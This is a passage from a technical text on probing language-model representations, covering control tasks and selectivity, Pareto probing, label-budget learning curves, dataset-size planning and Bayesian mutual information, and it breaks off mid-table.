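If the hidden layers are wide enough, each family contains the one before it. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units can pass on any number x unchanged, as max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), so a hidden layer of 2r units can reproduce every linear probe of rank r. Because the families are nested, the true usable information can't fall from one to the next. If the estimate falls, the richer probe has overfitted or its training has failed.

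The example in the previous section had three probes with estimates of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.70 bits, and only the highest mattered because the aim was to bound the encoded information. Suppose the probes were a linear probe and networks with one and two hidden layers. The linear probe then extracts 0.40 bits, the first hidden layer adds 0.25 and the second adds 0.05. Reporting only the 0.70 bits would not show that a linear probe can extract more than half of them.

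### Control tasks

These estimates show how much each family extracts, but they don't show how its probes do it. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe could score well by recognising each word and recalling the tag that it usually had in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure a probe's capacity for this kind of memorisation:

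1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags.
3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same kind, on the same representations, to predict the random tags.
5. Measure its accuracy on held-out sentences, and subtract this from the accuracy of the probe trained on real tags.

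The result is the selectivity. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe must learn each word's tag separately. It can only guess the tags of words that did not occur in training, which limits its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks that read the text in both directions. They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with 45 part-of-speech tags. The probes' hidden layers had 1,000 units by default. The table gives percentages, and small mismatches in selectivity are due to rounding.

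| Probe | Setting | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | Default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
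| Two hidden layers | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Two hidden layers | 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

With default settings, the hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. A linear probe can therefore extract nearly all the part-of-speech information that the probe with a hidden layer can. Reducing the layer to 10 units lowers accuracy by 0.1 points and raises selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6.

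Dropout slightly lowers the selectivity of both multilayer probes. Researchers use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but memorising the random tags creates little gap because the same words appear in the test sentences with the same tags.

Hewitt and Liang also tested a harder task, in which the probe must find the word that a given word depends on. For the control, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. They replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores each candidate word j for word i as hⱼᵀAhᵢ, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two words' vectors and A is a trained matrix. They chose the last setting for each probe by hand for high selectivity.

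| Probe | Setting | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | Default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear | Dropout of 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Bilinear | Weight decay of 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer | Default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| One hidden layer | Dropout of 0.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| One hidden layer | Weight decay of 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
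| Two hidden layers | Default | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Two hidden layers | Dropout of 0.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Two hidden layers | 50 units | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

Here the richer probes are several points more accurate, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function can't reach some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. The selectivity of the default bilinear probe is 6.6. (The running text of their paper gives 16.7, which belongs to the probe with dropout.)

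Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. A linear probe tags words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity is higher on the second, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may come from word identity, which is easier to read there because the layer is closer to the input. They also probed an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors, where accuracy was 96.3%, nearly the same as for the second layer, but selectivity was only 20.6. This evidence is indirect, because control accuracy measures how easily a probe could identify words, and a probe trained on real tags might rely on something else.

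### The dispute over simple and complex probes

Hewitt and Liang ask whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure, or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy" in their 2020 paper on information-theoretic probing. A probe's only input is R, so it can predict new labels only if R carries information about them. Learning the task from R is therefore the same as finding the information in R.

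Pimentel and colleagues also object to how control tasks work. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a language task. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. If 3% of test words are new and the most common tag is right for 14% of those, the table's accuracy is 1 − 0.03 × 0.86, or 97.4%. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people also learn words by memorising them.

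Hewitt and Liang's one-layer probe often mistook singular proper nouns ending in -s for plurals, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Their linear probe made this mistake less often. They suspect that the one-layer probe combined a sign of plurality with a sign of being a name, and so drew a distinction that ELMo doesn't make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the one-layer probe was more accurate overall, so the linear probe misreads the representation more often.

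Log loss shows why the two criteria favour different probes. Suppose that R identifies the word. Once someone has drawn the random tags, R also determines the control label, so no uncertainty remains and the whole control loss is divergence:

control loss = D_control,
real loss = H(Y|R) + D_real.

Selectivity measured in log loss is the control loss minus the real loss:

D_control − D_real − H(Y|R).

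For a given representation, H(Y|R) is the same for every probe, so selectivity depends only on how much worse the probe family fits arbitrary tags than real ones. A large D_control raises selectivity, but only D_real affects an estimate of I(Y;R). Selectivity helps determine whether the real labels are easier to extract than an arbitrary labelling of the same words.

Pimentel and colleagues concede that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract, and that simple probes may show how this information is arranged in a representation. They doubt that the number of layers in a probe measures how easy the information is to extract, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough.

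Zhu and Rudzicz argue that selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' gain are nearly equivalent because their errors differ only by terms that don't depend on the probe. Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of R, which is false when R identifies the word. They also trained probes in English, French and Spanish with more than 10,000 combinations of settings, and found a rank correlation between selectivity and gain of 0.09 to 0.16. They call this strong agreement because the accuracy and log-loss versions of each criterion correlated no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. All of these correlations are weak, so the experiment gives little reason to treat the criteria as interchangeable.

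### When the probe borrows capacity from the network

Another common check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. If the probe does well there too, little of its success comes from what the network learned. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which this check and selectivity led to opposite conclusions.

Li and colleagues used a prefix of 200 trainable vectors, placed before the sentence, as their probe. GPT-2's weights stayed frozen, and the model answered by predicting a special symbol that stood for a tag. They compared this probe with ordinary probes on part-of-speech tagging and on a control task that gave each word a random tag. The table gives accuracy in percent.

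| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On trained GPT-2, the prefix has the lowest selectivity of the three probes. On random GPT-2, its accuracy is barely above the 12.58% from always choosing the most common tag, so it seems to learn almost nothing on its own. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. A pretrained network can help a probe memorise random tags, for instance by making words easy to tell apart.

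The prefix is an unusual probe because it changes the activations it is supposed to measure, but the conclusion also holds for ordinary probes. The logistic probe's control accuracy rises from 35.76% on the random network to 48.75% on the trained one. It is therefore safest to use selectivity only to compare probes on a single representation.

### Control labels for position in a chain of thought

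A control task tests only for the shortcut its designers had in mind. For words, that shortcut is the word's identity, but Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had to rule out position.

In one experiment, researchers asked a language model to reason through a question step by step and saved its activation vector at every token of the reasoning. They then asked the same question with an instruction to answer at once, and replaced the final vector of that prompt with one of the saved vectors. The label was whether the model now answered correctly, and a linear probe predicted it from the saved vector. The probe was scored by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random successful vector above a random unsuccessful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Over 25 tasks, the AUROC averaged 0.836 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796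 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a vector's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore made two sets of control labels. The origin control gives all vectors at the same position one random label, drawn to preserve the overall success rate. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between the labels and the vectors.

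| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

A probe that uses only each position's success rate does only slightly better than guessing. The real probe beat the within-position control in all 50 combinations of model and task, though by only 0.042 for Qwen on causal judgement questions.

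The shuffling also breaks the link between a label and its question. Many vectors from easy questions may succeed, so a probe could gain from recognising that kind of question. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all vectors from a question in the same fold of the data, which prevents the probe from memorising individual questions, but it could still recognise easy kinds of question. Shuffling labels within each question would test for this.

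### Pareto probing

More capacity can raise accuracy and lower selectivity, so choosing a single probe means deciding how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) report the whole trade-off instead. They call a probe Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it, called the hypervolume, summarises how accurately simple and complex probes predict labels from a representation.

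Suppose that three probes have complexities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracies of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65. The last one is not optimal, because the middle one is simpler and more accurate. The best available accuracy is 0.60 for complexities from 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.70 from there to 1, so the hypervolume is

0.3 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.53.

Pimentel and colleagues used four measures of complexity. For linear probes, they took the rank of the weight matrix W and its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which describe how strongly W stretches its input in different directions. They controlled the norm by adding a penalty to the training loss:

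total training loss + λ‖W‖*,

where a larger λ forces a smaller norm. The other two measures work for any architecture. One is the accuracy that a probe reaches on its own training set after someone has shuffled the labels. The other shuffles the words as well, so that the probe can't use sentence structure to help it memorise. Unlike a control task, this gives each occurrence of a word its own random label, and it scores the probe on its training examples.

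In five languages, they compared BERT with fastText vectors, random word vectors, and one-hot vectors, which give each word its own index. In English, they also tested ALBERT and RoBERTa, two models based on BERT. For each combination of language, representation and task, they trained 100 linear probes and 50 probes with up to five layers.

With probe complexity measured by the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT on part-of-speech tagging at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In English, one-hot vectors were best for simple probes and ALBERT for complex ones. Judging representations only by simple probes would therefore suggest that one-hot vectors, which only identify the word, represent grammar better than BERT does. Pimentel and colleagues call that nonsensical and blame the task, because a lookup table of training labels already gets 72–87% of the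 tags right, depending on the language. Part of the one-hot vectors' advantage may also come from the set-up, since Pimentel and colleagues trained them along with the probe and kept the other representations fixed.

They then switched to dependency parsing, where the probe must find which word each word in a sentence depends on. They measured the probe's complexity by its accuracy on shuffled labels. The table gives hypervolumes.

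| Language | BERT | fastText | One-hot | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

BERT now leads in every language except Marathi, though ALBERT ties it in English at 0.57. RoBERTa reaches 0.54 in English. Pimentel and colleagues advise against publishing the hypervolume without the curve, because reducing the curve to a single number again obscures the trade-off.

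### Choosing a probe family

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) argue in *Probing artificial neural networks* that how expressive a probe should be depends on the research goal, and that researchers should state that goal.

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio made the usual case for linear probes in 2016. A network's output layer is linear up to the final conversion into probabilities, so earlier layers must put the information it uses into a linearly readable form. This argument is strongest for the last hidden layer. Later layers can still transform a middle layer's activations, and training doesn't require every property to be linearly readable there. A linear probe also has the advantage that it can't compute much itself. In the Othello model, for instance, a nonlinear probe could compute a piece's colour by combining whose turn it is with whether the piece belongs to that player.

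Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive a choice of family from symmetry. Suppose two networks give identical output scores for every input x, and each computes them by multiplying its final hidden vector by a matrix:

Λ₁h₁(x) = Λ₂h₂(x).

If both matrices have full rank and the vectors span the whole space, then h₂(x) = Mh₁(x) for a single invertible matrix M. If the output layers also add constants, this becomes an affine map, h₂(x) = Mh₁(x) + b. A probe family should therefore be able to produce the same scores before and after any such change of coordinates. Otherwise a property could look accessible in one network and inaccessible in another that behaves identically.

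Lee and Kondor also want the family to be shallow, meaning that its functions form a finite-dimensional linear space. They prove that, apart from the family containing only zero, the only families of continuous scores that meet both conditions are those consisting of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the case of degree 1.

This proof depends heavily on its definition of "shallow". Probes with one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units can also compute the same functions after a change of coordinates, because their incoming weights and constants can absorb M and b. They fail the definition only because the sum of two such networks generally needs 20 units, so they don't form a linear space. A limit on rank is also unaffected by the change of coordinates, since multiplying by an invertible matrix preserves rank. But the nuclear norm can change. If every activation doubles, halving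 a probe's weights gives the same predictions with half the measured complexity. Comparisons between representations that use this norm, as in *Pareto Probing*, therefore depend partly on the scale of the activations.

In Lee and Kondor's experiments, some labels needed a probe of exactly degree 2. They placed two random signs in a 64-dimensional space and tested whether probes could tell if the signs were equal. Linear probes got 50.1% right, and quadratic probes got 100%. Subject-verb agreement has the same structure, because it depends on whether two words match in number. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes on words in Pythia-410m, a language model, and used the 60 scores for each subject-verb pair to predict whether the pair agreed. A linear combination of the scores had an AUROC of 0.755 and a full quadratic one 0.872, but a product of two weighted sums, plus linear terms, reached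 0.955. The full quadratic family contains this smaller family, but it overfitted because it has 1,891 coefficients instead of fewer than 200. Its estimate of usable information was therefore lower, although a richer family must allow at least as much.

The symmetry is exact only at the final layer. For components deeper in the network, *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2022) proposes giving the probe the same architecture as the component that receives the representation. Usable information then measures how much information that component could extract. At the output layer, this probe is linear.

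They applied the principle to attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that see several words at once. An attention head computes a score for words i and j from their vectors,

αᵢⱼ = (Krᵢ)ᵀ(Qrⱼ),

where K and Q are matrices, and turns the scores in each row into weights wᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The score is a polynomial of degree 2 in the two vectors. The probe has the same form, but its matrices start out random and learn to predict the sentence's dependency tree. Each possible tree gets a probability proportional to the product of the weights on its links. In a two-word sentence with an added root, only two trees are possible. If the products are 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, the first tree has a probability of 0.42/0.48, or 87.5%, and a log loss of 0.19 bits if it is correct. For longer sentences, a theorem about counting trees gives the total without listing them all.

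Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The attention probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90%, from BERT's seventh layer, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa. A version that forced K and Q to be equal, as in some earlier probes, extracted at most 23 bits. Results for an untrained transformer were much lower, so training had made the trees accessible to a component of this form. The 90% figure may be too high, because the 31.2-bit estimate comes from another probe and could be too low.

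A trained probe shows what an attention head could extract with suitable weights. When Pimentel and colleagues used the weights from BERT's own heads instead, no single head produced anything close to the correct trees. BERT might spread this information over several heads or not use it.

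## Measuring accessibility by limiting the number of labels

Usable information assumes unlimited labels, so it does not measure how many labeled examples a probe needs to find the best function in its family. Two representations can have equal usable information even if a probe needs ten examples on one and ten thousand on the other. To measure that difference, researchers fix the probe family and vary the number of labels n.

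### Building a loss-data curve

Researchers build a loss-data curve, the plot of held-out log loss against n, as follows:

1. Set aside one test set and use it at every budget.
2. Choose budgets that grow by a constant factor, such as 10, 20, 40 and 80.
3. Draw several random training sets at each budget.
4. Train a new probe on each draw, and retune its regularisation (the penalty that keeps its weights small) at every budget.
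5. Plot the mean test loss at each budget, with its spread across the draws.

The budgets grow by a constant factor because ten extra labels greatly affect a probe trained on ten labels but barely affect one trained on a thousand. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) used 20 budgets between 2 and 1,024 on 113 yes-or-no labels.

Every representation in a comparison should get the same draws of labelled examples. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) does this with five draws at each of seven budgets, from 1 to 256 labelled documents per class, and subtracts one method's accuracy from another's within each draw before averaging. Suppose five draws give losses of 0.62, 0.48, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.64 bits on one representation, and 0.58, 0.45, 0.66, 0.52 and 0.59 on another. The means differ by 0.04 bits. If the two sets of losses are treated as unrelated, this difference has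 a standard error of 0.05, so it could easily be chance. But a lucky draw helps both probes, so the differences within each draw vary much less, from 0.03 to 0.05 bits, and their mean has a standard error of only 0.004.

*Beyond Token Scale* also summarises each curve by its average accuracy over the logarithm of n, which gives every doubling of the number of labels the same weight. Instead, adding up the log loss label by label gives a code length.

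The limit on labels must also include those used for tuning. With up to 3 labels, Kantamneni and colleagues choose the settings that fit the training labels best. With 4 to 12 they hold out two labels at a time, with 13 to 128 they use six-fold cross-validation, and above that they hold out a fifth of the labels. By contrast, Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, used a separate set of 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations to decide when to stop training, so even the probes with a nominal limit of 10 labels depended on hundreds of others.

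Without suitable regularisation, more labels can make a probe worse. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) studies linear regression on 500 input features, with true weights of length 1 and noise of variance 0.25. In this setting, standard formulas give unregularised regression an expected squared error of 1.00 with 250 examples, about 14 with 510 and 0.50 with 1,000. Always predicting zero gives 1.25. Near 500 examples, the regression can only just fit every training example, including the noise, and doing so often requires huge weights.

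Nakkiran and colleagues proved that with the best penalty on the squared weights, the expected error in this setting never rises as the sample grows. They also constructed a different case in which it rises even with the best penalty. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves from many classifiers and datasets, shows that irregular curves are more common than researchers had thought. Plotting the measured points is therefore safer than reporting only a smooth formula.

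### The level of a curve and its speed

A fitted formula is still useful for separating how high a curve ends from how quickly it gets there. Checkervarty trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction, with eight draws at each of seven budgets from 10 to 590 conversations. The formula for the AUROC was

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ),

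where L is the starting level, U the final level and k the steepness. When n = m the fraction is one half, so m is the number of labels at which the probe has made half of its total gain.

The median m was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for following instructions. The concept and the test distribution explained 42–45% of the variance in log m. The probed model, the model that wrote the training conversations, and the prompt given to that writing model together explained less than 10%. A slow curve may therefore reflect the label more than the representation. For all three concepts, a typical kind of conversation reached half its gain with 7 to 11 examples of that kind. Following instructions took longer because examples of one kind of failure helped less with the others.

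A representation with a smaller m does not always perform better with few labels. For example, one curve might rise from 0.5 to 0.6 with m = 20 and another from 0.5 to 0.9 with m = 40, both with k = 1. With 20 labels, the first reaches 0.55 and the second 0.63, even though the second is slower as measured by m.

### How many labels it takes to tell two probes apart

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a way to plan the size of a probing dataset. Researchers run a small pilot study, note the difference in accuracy between two probes, and ask how many training labels would keep each probe within half that difference of the best accuracy in its family. For a family of |F| possible probes and a failure probability of δ, a standard bound gives

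n = 8 · ln(2|F|/δ) / (difference in accuracy)².

Zhu and colleagues recommend 22,263 training labels for logistic probes on 768 activations, given a pilot difference of 13.1 percentage points. This figure is too low because they counted 2³² × 769 possible probes. A logistic probe has 769 parameters, including its constant, and each takes one of 2³² values, so there are (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ possible probes. The correct count raises the recommendation to about 7.9 million labels. The bound is far too cautious for planning an experiment because it has to cover every probe in the family at once.

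Their simulations do not rely on the bound. They use McNemar's test, which looks only at the test examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If b examples favour the first probe and c favour the second, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that one probe alone is right on 6.5% of examples and the other alone on 3.5%, a difference of 3 points. With 200 test examples the expected counts are 13 and 7, and χ² is 1.8. With 1,000 they are 65 and 35, and χ² is 9. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference, and researchers usually want at least 0.8. Here that takes about 900 test examples. A difference of 1 point, with the same amount of disagreement, would take about nine times as many.

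The table gives the test sizes at which the simulations reached a power of 0.8. Each test set came with four times as many training labels. GloVe, like fastText, gives each word a fixed vector.

| Comparison | Label | Test examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and BERT after 200 training steps on scrambled text | Whether two words are swapped | 256 |
| BERT and GloVe | Past or present tense | 4,096 (1,024 was too few) |
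| GloVe with and without noise of variance 0.1 | Past or present tense | 1,024 |
| GloVe with and without noise of variance 0.03 | Past or present tense | Up to 16,384 |
| Logistic probe and probe with 20 hidden units, both on BERT | Whether two words are swapped | More than 16,384 |

The first comparison was easy because the accuracies differed by 9 to 15 points. In the last comparison, they differed by only 1 or 2 points, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that there may be no real difference.

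Researchers who use log loss can choose the size of the test set in the same way. If the difference between two probes' losses on one example has a standard deviation of s, detecting a mean difference of Δ with a power of 0.8 takes about (2.8 · s/Δ)² test examples, which is 784 when s = 0.5 bits and Δ = 0.05 bits. Both calculations treat the trained probes as fixed, so they account for variation from sampling the test examples but not the training examples. With few training labels, variation from the training sample can be larger, and a larger test set doesn't reduce it.

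### Trained and untrained encoders

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) showed early on that the number of labels used to train a probe can change the conclusion. They trained LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word, as language models, as English-to-German translators, or as autoencoders, which reproduce their input. They left other LSTMs with random weights.

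Zhang and Bowman's probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. It predicted each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, or its supertag, one of 1,327 tags that describe how the word combines with its neighbours. They trained the probe on all the labelled sentences, on 10% of them, and on 1%, which is a few hundred sentences. The table gives accuracy in percent for the better of each network's two LSTM layers. The baseline assigns each word its most frequent tag in the training labels.

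| Encoder | Part of speech: 100% of labels | 10% | 1% | Supertag: 100% of labels | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way language model, 63 million sentences | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 83.9 |
| Translation, 5 million | 96.0 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 81.2 |
| Autoencoder, 15 million | 93.1 | 90.3 | 82.3 | 84.5 | 78.9 | 68.7 |
| Untrained | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
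| Most common tag for the word | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

With all the labels, the untrained network is only 3.2 points behind the language model on part of speech. With 1% of the labels, it is 20.3 points behind and worse than the baseline. It slightly outperforms the autoencoder on both tasks with all the labels, but trails it by 7.8 points on both with 1%.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, which takes many labels. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from the activations at a given position. Probes on untrained networks did better than probes on any trained network. Nearby words are therefore easy to recover from the untrained network's activations, and a probe with enough labels can learn the grammar from them. Training puts the grammatical information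 into a form that a probe can learn from far fewer examples.

With the fewest labels, mixing in context lowers the probe's accuracy. In the untrained network, a probe trained on 1% of the labels gets 79.1% of the parts of speech right from the word vectors that enter the first LSTM layer, and 74.5% from that layer's output. With all the labels, the probe does better on the layer's output, at 93.7% compared with 90.2% on the word vectors.

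The tables give one accuracy for each subset size and don't show how much it varies across draws. But a second untrained network gave nearly the same results, and a 20-point difference is much too large to come from ordinary variation between draws.

### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, turned the idea of limited labels into a definition of information. They describe the probe as a Bayesian agent. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its possible parameters, and updates it on a dataset d of n labelled examples. It then holds two beliefs about a new label, q(y|d) without the representation and q(y|r,d) with it. Bayesian mutual information is the drop in log loss from the first to the second:

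I_q(R→Y | d) = E[log₂ 1/q(y|d)] − E[log₂ 1/q(y|r,d)].

The averages are over the true distribution of examples, so an agent gets no credit for mistaken confidence. The definition is close to the accessible information H(Y) − L(F, T, n), but its baseline is a guesser who has to learn the base rates from the same n examples, whereas accessible information assumes that the guesser knows them.

Pimentel and Cotterell give an example in which the result is negative. Take the case of two values. The label Y and the representation R are independent fair coin flips, so their mutual information is zero. The agent has seen no data, and its prior leads it to expect R and Y to match. Without R it gives each label a probability of 1/2, and its loss is 1 bit. With R it gives the matching label 2/3 and the other 1/3. The two match only half the time, so the loss is

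½ · log₂(3/2) + ½ · log₂ 3 ≈ 1.085 bits,

and the Bayesian mutual information is 1 − 1.085 = −0.085 bits. The agent would do better to ignore R. If we averaged over the agent's own beliefs instead of the true distribution, it would seem to have gained 0.082 bits.

Negative values are possible because both beliefs can be wrong. Let D₀ be the divergence of the belief without R from the truth, and D₁ the average divergence of the belief with R. Then

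I_q(R→Y | d) = I(Y;R) − D₁ + D₀.

In the example, I(Y;R) and D₀ are both zero, and D₁ is 0.085 bits. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that Bayesian mutual information can't exceed I(Y;R) if the agent's direct belief about the base rates is at least as accurate as the average of its predictions over R. Processing R can raise Bayesian mutual information, as it can usable information, because changing the form of R can lower D₁.

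### Labels and probe families on one map

As the number of labels grows, Bayesian mutual information approaches a limit that depends on the probe family. If the family contains the true probabilities and the prior doesn't rule them out, the limit under standard conditions is the mutual information I(Y;R). If the family doesn't contain them, the limit is the usable information for that family.

The two limits connect the measures for label budgets with those for probe families. The expected log loss of a probe with n labels splits into three parts:

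L(F, T, n) = H(Y|R) + D_V + E(n).

D_V is the smallest divergence the family allows, as before, and E(n) is the extra loss from training on only n labels with the given algorithm. Subtracting the loss from H(Y) gives the entries below.

| | n labels | Unlimited labels, perfect training |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricted family** | I(Y;R) − D_V − E(n) | Usable information: I(Y;R) − D_V |
| **Family that contains the true probabilities** | I(Y;R) − E(n) | Encoded information: I(Y;R) |

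Bayesian mutual information belongs in the left-hand column, with the small correction D₀ for learning the base rates. In the parity example, D_V is the full 1 bit for a logistic probe on the raw bits. For the probe that solves for the subset, D_V is zero, but E(5) is nearly 1 bit and the error falls almost to zero with 30 labels. On the noisy copy of the label, D_V is zero even for a logistic probe, and E(5) is about 0.09 bits.

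We can't tell from a low score at a single label budget which term is responsible. Adding labels reduces only E(n). Using a richer probe family reduces D_V but often increases E(n), because the probe has more functions to choose from.

### Random, fastText and BERT vectors with few labels

Pimentel and Cotterell measured these curves in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, again for part-of-speech and dependency labels. In each language they made 50 runs for each task, with training sets that grew by a constant factor from a single example to the whole treebank (a corpus with grammatical labels). For each run they randomly picked a probe with zero, one or two hidden layers and trained it separately on every representation: random word vectors, fastText vectors and the vectors of BERT-like models.

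On part of speech, the random vectors start far behind fastText and slowly approach it as the number of labels increases, most clearly in English. This gap, like the one between word indices and fastText vectors in Tamil, arises because the probe has to learn about each word separately.

In English, probes extracted the most information from ALBERT. In the other three languages, BERT did about as well as fastText. *Pareto Probing* had called for harder tasks because part-of-speech tagging hardly distinguished the representations. Pimentel and Cotterell reply that the task is hard enough when there are few labels.

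For dependency labels, the curves were still rising at the full size of the treebanks. With the fewest labelled examples, fastText vectors gave positive values, but the BERT-like vectors gave negative ones, meaning that a probe would have done better without them. Counting negative values as zero would have hidden this.

The runs vary the probe and the budget together and do not repeat each size, so only the overall trend is informative. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023), in *Probing Graph Representations*, later applied linear probes and Bayesian mutual information with growing datasets to networks that process molecules. They found that some untrained networks encode as much about certain chemical properties as pretrained ones.

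### When the number of dimensions decides the result

Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the negative values to overfitting, caused by high-dimensional vectors and a weak prior. The effect of dimension is easy to see in a linear probe, which fits n examples with two possible labels if w·rᵢ + b equals the label, +1 or −1, for each example i. This gives n equations in d + 1 unknowns, where d is the number of activations. Unless the examples line up in some special way, the equations have a solution for any labels whenever n is at most d + 1. The standard BERT vector has 768 activations, so a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of 769 words. Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, likewise warn that linear separation becomes very likely as the dimension grows.

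Once a logistic probe separates its training examples, scaling up its weights always lowers the training loss, and only the prior or penalty limits them. The prior in this experiment had a standard deviation of 10 for each weight. With 768 activations of size about 1, the weighted sum then has a standard deviation of 10 × √768, or about 277. A sum of 10 already gives a probability of 0.99995, and a mistake at that confidence adds 14.4 bits to the loss. This prior therefore does little to prevent overconfidence. Pimentel and Cotterell also used the single most probable set of weights. A full Bayesian calculation would average over all plausible sets and usually make more cautious predictions.

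The scale of the activations matters too, because doubling every activation has the same effect on a linear probe as doubling the prior's standard deviation. The advantage of fastText at small budgets could therefore come from fewer dimensions (its published vectors have 300), smaller activations or a better arrangement of the information, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

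*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) measured the effect of dimension in 169 image encoders. It separated the error that remains because a linear probe can't use the representation from the error due to limited labels, which are similar to D_V and E(n). More dimensions reduced the first error and increased the second. With all the ImageNet labels, the encoders SwAV and MSN reached 76% and 74% accuracy. With three labels per class, SwAV fell to 37% and MSN only to 63%.

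Encoders differ in many ways besides dimension, so Dubois and colleagues also took representations of different sizes from the same encoder. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | Dimensions | All labels | 1% of labels | Three per class |
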